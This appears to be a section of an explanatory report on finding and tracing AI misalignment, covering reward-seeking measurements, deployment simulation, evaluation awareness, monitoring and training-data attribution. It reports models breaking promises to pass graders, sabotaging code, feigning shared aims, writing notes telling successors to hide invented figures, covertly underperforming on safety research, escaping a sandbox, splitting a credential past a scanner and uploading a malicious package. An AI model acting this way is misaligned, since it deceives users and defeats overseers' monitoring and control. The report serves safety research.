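The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one version of the fake documents, the grader rewarded finishing by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. They tested the model on a coding task where it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish.

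| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

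The late checkpoint had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the fake documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. The model might break its promises again once it believed that the grader rewarded something else, even though a developer could take the change as a successful repair.

### Validation, objections and limits

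To test whether the gap measures what they intended, the researchers first trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

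A second validation used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained separately. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests, and they learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average gap between the grader and the three other parties for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Original | Trained to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
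| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models learned something broader than a single trick. The measurement also matches Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

The o3 result may instead reflect later checkpoints absorbing fake documents better or reasoning for longer. The flat gaps between the other parties are evidence against this but don't rule it out, because better absorption would strengthen an existing preference for the grader while leaving a near-zero gap unchanged. The researchers examined these and several other explanations separately and found none that adequately accounted for the growth.

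In public discussion of the study, a reader suggested that safety training might have made OpenAI's preferences win. The results from the o3 checkpoints do not show whether this is true or how the released o3 would behave. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b did have safety training and still favored the grader over users by 29 points, so safety training does not always remove the preference.

The invented preferences are another weakness. A company's leadership is unlikely to have strong views on quotation marks, and a model may give less weight to an implausible claim. Højmark and colleagues accept that differences in plausibility could bias the size of any single gap, but argue that they cannot explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint received the same kind of documents. The study also left out other possible influences, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior.

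Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which predates the study, argues that researchers who focus on reward alone will miss similar motives that are at least as plausible. The study's definition of a reward-seeker covers some of these motives. It includes both a model that satisfies its grader to avoid modification and one that values the grader's approval for its own sake. These two models could behave very differently once the grader lost its power over them, but the gap does not distinguish between them.

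The method may also stop working. Another reader asked whether it works partly because no developer yet uses such a measurement in training, so models have not learned to distrust the documents. One of the researchers replied that fake documents might fail on more capable models, which would be better at noticing false beliefs. Models already sometimes fail to recall the documents during complex tasks, so a small gap could mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the training did not work. A large gap is more informative, but the fine-tuned copy that produced it may differ from the original model in unintended ways.

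Evidence from inside the network would help show whether a model learned the task or the grader, and Anthropic has published some. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that the model had not put into words in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. Anthropic described the changes in behavior as mostly superficial, affecting habits of style and presentation.

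### When reward hacking leads to other misbehavior

The hackers that Redwood trained became more sensitive to their grader in general. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking can generalize much further. Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about hacking strategies, through fake documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by RL on some of the company's real coding environments, where it learned to hack, as they expected.

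The model also misbehaved in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code, including code for the study itself. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests, but the misbehavior persisted on agent tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed it.

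Three mitigations worked in that experiment: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack but showed much less of the other misbehavior, probably because training no longer rewarded behavior the model associated with breaking the rules.

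Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as only a partial remedy. They cite a 2026 finding by Dubiński and colleagues that common interventions can hide the misbehavior so that it appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic's set-up also made hacking easier to learn, since the researchers supplied the strategies and chose the environments. The experiment shows that this kind of generalization can happen in realistic training, but not how often.

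### Instructions in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries

In September 2026, OpenAI published reports of six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. One involved summaries of long tasks. When a task's history becomes too long, the model summarizes it, and a fresh instance of the model continues from the summary. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries sometimes included instructions to conceal its mistakes.

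Infobae's *OpenAI descubre que sus modelos de IA dejaban notas a sus sucesores* (2026) describes two cases. An agent building a financial model could not find the historical data the user had requested. In its summary, it proposed inventing "reasonable" figures for 2024 and told the next instance to disclose this only if the user asked. Another agent, compiling a supplier directory from saved copies of documents, noticed that the sources might not match its labels and advised against mentioning this in the final version unless necessary.

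The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports that such instructions appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by the later GPT-6 Astra. The share of tasks affected could be much higher. If each task required ten summaries and the instructions appeared independently, about 20% of Sol's tasks would contain at least one. They probably cluster in tasks where something has gone wrong, which would make the share smaller. The training run ended on May 30, and a monitoring system detected the behavior on July 9, nearly six weeks later.

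According to TRT Haber, OpenAI says misleading answers earned higher rewards during training, which encouraged the model to carry misleading strategies from one summary to the next. This fits how RL assigns credit. If the algorithm treats the summary and the final answer as parts of one rollout, as GRPO would, a high score for the answer also reinforces the instruction in the summary that led to it. A grader that sees only the finished workbook can't lower the score because of that instruction.

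The incident is not clear evidence of reward-seeking. The reported notes are about the user and the finished file and don't mention a grader. A model could learn to write such notes simply because similar ones came before high scores.

It is also unclear how often the instructions worked. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), later instances of Sol did not follow them in the two cases above. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) mentions another case in which the next instance followed the instructions. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased Astra model tried to get its successor to ignore the usual restrictions.

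OpenAI says it has fixed the problem. Astra's lower rate is encouraging, but it could mean that the newer model words its instructions in ways the monitor misses. METR raised the same concern after testing Sol. According to The Decoder, METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious Sol's cheating was, and said it could be more worried if a future model showed far fewer visible signs of cheating.

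## Finding failures before and after release

OpenAI found the instructions in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries only after training ended. Developers try to catch such failures sooner with fixed tests, expert testers, automated audits and replays of real conversations. Some failures still appear only when people use the model.

### Fixed tests and expert testers

When developers discover a failure, they often write a fixed set of tasks that tend to trigger it and run every later model on them. A rising failure rate shows that an old problem has returned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists such tests for GPT-6.2. They cover getting around restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, taking destructive actions, and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. Fixed tests can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. Their failure rates are also a poor estimate of how often a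 model fails in ordinary use, because developers choose tasks that are likely to go wrong.

Expert testers can investigate anything that seems odd, including problems that have no name yet, as some did with GPT-4o before its launch. But they can read only a limited number of responses. If a failure occurs in 35 of every 100,000 responses, a tester who reads 500 ordinary ones has about a 16% chance of seeing it, and may not recognize it. Testers do better with rare but severe failures when they can directly test the situations that might cause them. This is why OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still calls for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

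### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one model probes another. In Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, an auditor model invents a situation and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript for severe problems such as deception, help with misuse and attempts to escape oversight. Anthropic's Bloom takes a description of one behavior, generates many scenarios meant to elicit it, and measures how often it appears.

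OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task or the environment after each attempt. OpenAI reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Ordinary traffic might not produce such cases for months. But adjusting a scenario until the model fails doesn't show how often the failure will occur in practice, and the model may detect that the scenario is artificial.

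An auditing tool's overall score may also measure more ordinary behavior than the developer expects. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned response. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

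This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and mundane. Perhaps a model that behaves well in everyday chat also tends to behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's totals may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Until someone finds out, a developer worried about severe failures should read Petri's transcripts and not rely on the total.

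### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on conversations that users had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
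2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading prompt for each, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast for after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

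The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including 11 kinds of harmful content or conversation and nine others such as lying about tools. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the results may not apply to them.

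One of the categories, "Misrepresenting Work Completion", covers the coding assistant's false claim about its tests. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 281 such cases per 100,000 responses, and OpenAI later measured 259.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a fixed test of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covered nine categories of disallowed content. The other used the previous model's rates unchanged.

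The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Nine categories across three releases gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts, the fixed test, in seven (54%). The two methods differed on only five cases. In three of those, Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from either the old or the new model, so it predicted no change. The scores were closer over all 27 cases, with the simulation right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

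Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so any sensible forecast will rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

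The researchers preregistered their main hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than an assumption of no change. The results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error on the measure chosen beforehand was slightly larger (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

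The evidence that the simulation predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers' original forecasts, filed before the release, showed no statistically significant advantage (p = 0.13). They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts after the release, before looking at the outcomes. The final result was p = 0.047, but they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

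### The miss on calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. When the researchers later simulated that release, the automated audit found the behavior, so OpenAI could have learned of it in time. Calculator hacking was the only important new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in this ChatGPT traffic, and it was fairly common, so the result provides little evidence about how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

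For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three.

To trace the error, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the simulation now used real requests to that model, any remaining gap had to come mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Those differences accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used for real traffic, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold in a perfectly faithful simulation.

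Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run commands and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' replies. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past replies, and read-only network services. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated replies, so a different judge might notice flaws that it missed.

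### Forecasts from public conversations

Because outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than chance.

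Sheahan and Carroll's related analysis of five models shows where public data fails. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, even though the conversations predate that model by more than a year. But for the six categories most closely linked to agents, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. People who chatted with GPT-3.5 in 2023 rarely asked it to carry out long tasks with tools. An outside auditor could use WildChat to check for common conversational failures, but would need newer data to check a coding agent.

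### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognizes it is being tested. If this changes what the model does, its test results won't match its behavior in real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models in the study also answered "test" too often.

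Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a transcript came from a test, searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
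| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The near-perfect recognition of ordinary tests is less alarming than it looks, because some of them were mathematics and coding benchmarks and the model often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The low figures for simulated conversations are more useful because they suggest that replaying real requests removes most of these clues. For agents, however, OpenAI warned later in 2026 that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the agent is being tested, and that newer models are better at detecting these inconsistencies.

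OpenAI published a study in November 2026 that compared how well six models respected warnings during a test task and in similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

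The models' behavior seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognized it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its inputs, it respected warnings 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers matched tests to real sessions only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

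None of these measurements can detect a model's awareness of being tested if the model doesn't express it in its reasoning. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its 2026 risk report and says its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *N* independent conversations contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

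*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per 100,000. The true rate could still be about that high, and a service with 10 million conversations a day would then have about 300 failures daily.

The formula holds only if the grader catches every failure and the conversations are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 / *N*. A thousand conversations from one user provide much less information than a thousand from different users.

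OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in ten million.

### Searching where failures are likely

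Selective sampling finds rare failures faster by concentrating on conversations more likely to contain them. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes one such method, the company's LASER, as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth examining. A logistic classifier is a simple model that takes little compute to run. It estimates a probability, here from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In a recursive search of this kind, the classifier picks conversations likely to contain failures, a reasoning model grades them, and the classifier learns from the grades before picking the next batch.

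The failure rate in such a sample will be much too high. Suppose a million invented conversations contain 100 failures, or 10 per 100,000. A classifier marks 10,000 conversations as suspicious, and the developer can grade 10,000 in total.

| Group | Conversations | Failures | Graded at random | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Other | 990,000 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.16 |

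The developer would expect to find about 16 failures in this sample of 10,000, compared with one in a simple random sample of the same size. The extra failures help an engineer who needs examples to study, but they make the sample's failure rate about 160 per 100,000, which is 16 times the true rate.

To correct the estimate, the developer multiplies each failure by the number of conversations it represents. Each graded conversation in the suspicious group represents five, so 16 failures there count as 80. Each graded conversation in the other group represents about 124. The developer will most likely find no failures in that group, which makes the estimate 8 per 100,000. The estimate is right on average, but a single failure in that group would raise it to about 20 per 100,000.

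Selective sampling also provides little evidence that a failure is absent elsewhere. By the 3 / *N* rule, finding no failures in 8,000 conversations is still consistent with about 370 among the other 990,000.

Content moderators already use this correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that selective sampling raised the share of violating items in the sample 6- to 11-fold. It uses a weighted estimator to recover the true rate. Williams and colleagues suggest adding something similar to Deployment Simulation.

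Researchers have also tried to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of many prompts is to cause a failure. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, so researchers can extrapolate to up to a thousand times more prompts than they tested. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safety-trained version of the model being studied, in which the harmful behavior is common. They tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, so it may not work as well on larger ones.

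### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, a developer can monitor real tasks, which include situations that no test designer imagined. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier version of this monitoring system, which reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and flagged problems within 30 minutes. The system caught every incident that employees had reported and others they had not.

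Monitoring can also look for failures that nobody has defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to search conversations for signs in the user's replies that something went wrong, then diagnose the problem. Like other user feedback, this would probably miss failures that users don't notice, such as the coding assistant's false test report.

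Monitors can miss failures that people notice while using a model. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that Astra added needless requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when working on safety research. OpenAI's researchers noticed this in their own work, but the company's misalignment monitors did not flag it, and in most sessions the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. In a test OpenAI then built from matched coding tasks, Astra satisfied about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. One of the researchers said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and that the model might have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse openly.

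Incident reports from employees, users or outsiders can reveal failures that every automated check missed. But somebody has to notice the problem, and by then it may have caused harm.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not covered.

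OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming challenge only to Slack, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead, so a test with a shorter task or a less persistent model might not have revealed the problem. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while the program was running. A monitor that checked each action separately might not have flagged any of these steps.

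OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and let users inspect sessions more closely. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

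OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it couldn't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also did not publish the number of cases.

### Anthropic's audits before release

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 systems installed it.

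Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had seen milder recklessness and self-serving reasoning in earlier models, but had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. A test can reveal a tendency without showing how far a model will take it in situations the test doesn't cover.

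Finding the incidents afterwards was also difficult. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. That search had missed a group of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, although Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts.

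Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably. Other monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic can't tell whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

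## Tracing a failure to its cause

The same false sentence can come from a misleading system prompt, a broken tool or a reward signal. Each cause needs a different repair, so a developer has to work out what produced a failure before fixing it.

### From one bad output to a testable cause

An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure with the same model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings. Models pick tokens partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. Ten reruns will almost always reproduce a failure that occurs 30% of the time, but they will miss one that occurs 3% of the time in about three out of four attempts. The engineer repeats the prompt, and others like it, until the estimate of the failure rate is precise enough to detect a change. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 10% requires about 60 runs of each version.

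Next, the engineer reads perhaps 50 to 100 failing outputs, notes the first thing that went wrong in each, since later mistakes often follow from it, and groups the notes. In one group of the invented coding sessions, the claim that "all 42 tests pass" might follow a test command that timed out, while in another it might follow a long edit that used up the allowed steps. The two groups may have different causes. The engineer should also read some successful sessions on the same tasks, to avoid blaming something that happens in those too.

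The engineer then compares failure rates across model versions, settings, tools and types of request. A high rate in one group narrows the search but doesn't establish a cause, because people who choose a particular setting may also make different kinds of requests. To test a suspected cause, the engineer changes it and holds everything else fixed.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Main cost |
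|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Remove the suspected sentence and rerun | A few dozen runs |
| Tool | Replace the tool's reply with a normal one and rerun | A few dozen runs |
| Reward signal | Edit only the suspected feature of an output and rescore it, then retrain without the signal | Little for rescoring, a training run for the full test |
| Fine-tuning data | Retrain from the same checkpoint without the suspected examples | A training run |
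| Pretraining | Check whether the base model already shows the habit | Little, but changing the pretraining data is rarely affordable |

Running the same prompts on saved checkpoints takes little compute and can show which training stage to search. But a failure can have two causes, each sufficient to produce it alone. Removing only one then leaves the failure in place, so an engineer who tests them one at a time may wrongly rule out both.

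### The goblin investigation

OpenAI followed many of these steps when it investigated its models' goblin metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

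These percentages don't show how common the words were, and OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time. Raw counts also include appropriate uses. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a model's output with text written for similar purposes and readers.

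The first strong clue came with GPT-5.4, when mentions rose further. Many came from conversations in which users had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with all other responses, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

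(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This is a correlation. The prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which OpenAI says explains part of the quirkiness, and people who chose the setting may have talked about fantasy more often. When OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop suggests that the setting caused many of them, but it does not show how the model learned to make them.

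Mentions of goblins and gremlins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

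Matching outputs by task rules out the possibility that goblins merely appeared in tasks with high scores, but it doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Outputs that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favored that. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the otherwise identical output would test whether the word mattered, but OpenAI's post doesn't describe such a test. It also omits the size of the score difference and the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If scores were unrelated to creatures and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favor creatures about 1% of the time.

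The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain goblins elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. With invented numbers, for example, if the rate rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it would rise from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the personality training. The timing fits that conclusion, but if another part of training also favored whimsical metaphors, it could have raised both rates. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would show how much that reward contributed.

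GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", which fits OpenAI's explanation that model outputs had carried the habit into later training. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of the data these examples made up, or compare models trained with and without them. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. Because it made both changes, a later drop in goblin mentions would not show which change caused it. The post also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favored creatures.

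In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small models to show four behaviors, including mentioning goblins. They taught each behavior under 15 different system prompts, then measured how much more often it occurred under the training prompt than under the others. A goblin habit taught under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits taught under some other prompts appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

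The researchers could partly predict this before training by comparing the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Larger differences correlated with narrower habits (0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). They then trained a model under a playful prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would without the prompt. This reduced the later gap between the training prompt and the others from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points for goblins, and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. The results make OpenAI's account of transfer plausible, although these small models learned about goblins by imitation and OpenAI's learned from a reward.

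### Tracing behavior to training examples

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but no single word identifies the training examples that taught a coding assistant to claim it had run tests. An engineer needs another way to find those examples.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without a given example, but nobody can afford to do this for hundreds of thousands of examples. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model. Let *θ* be the model's parameters, *L*(*z*) the loss on training example *z*, and *f* the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the false sentence. Giving *z* slightly more weight in training changes *f* at the rate

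influence = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the loss on the example changes with each parameter, and ∇*f* describes how *f* changes with each parameter. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for some parameters moving more easily than others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

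Newer methods avoid *H*. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tests one on a failure that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints differed. For each prompt, they subtracted the SFT checkpoint's average internal activity on the refusal from its average activity on the compliant answer. They averaged these differences to get a probe. They then made the same subtraction for the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 DPO preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the request was typically harmful or explicit, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

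A close match shows only that a pair resembles the failure. To test whether such pairs caused it, the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

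This is good evidence that the pairs contributed, though more than a third of the behavior remained after their removal. Two other ranking methods, one based on gradients and one using GPT-5-mini as a judge, reduced the behavior less when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs but more when they removed only a few.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 does not include building the probe. The researchers began with 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, both with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then graded all 3.2 million responses. At the judge's price per response, that would cost roughly $2,000, and each retraining run costs extra.

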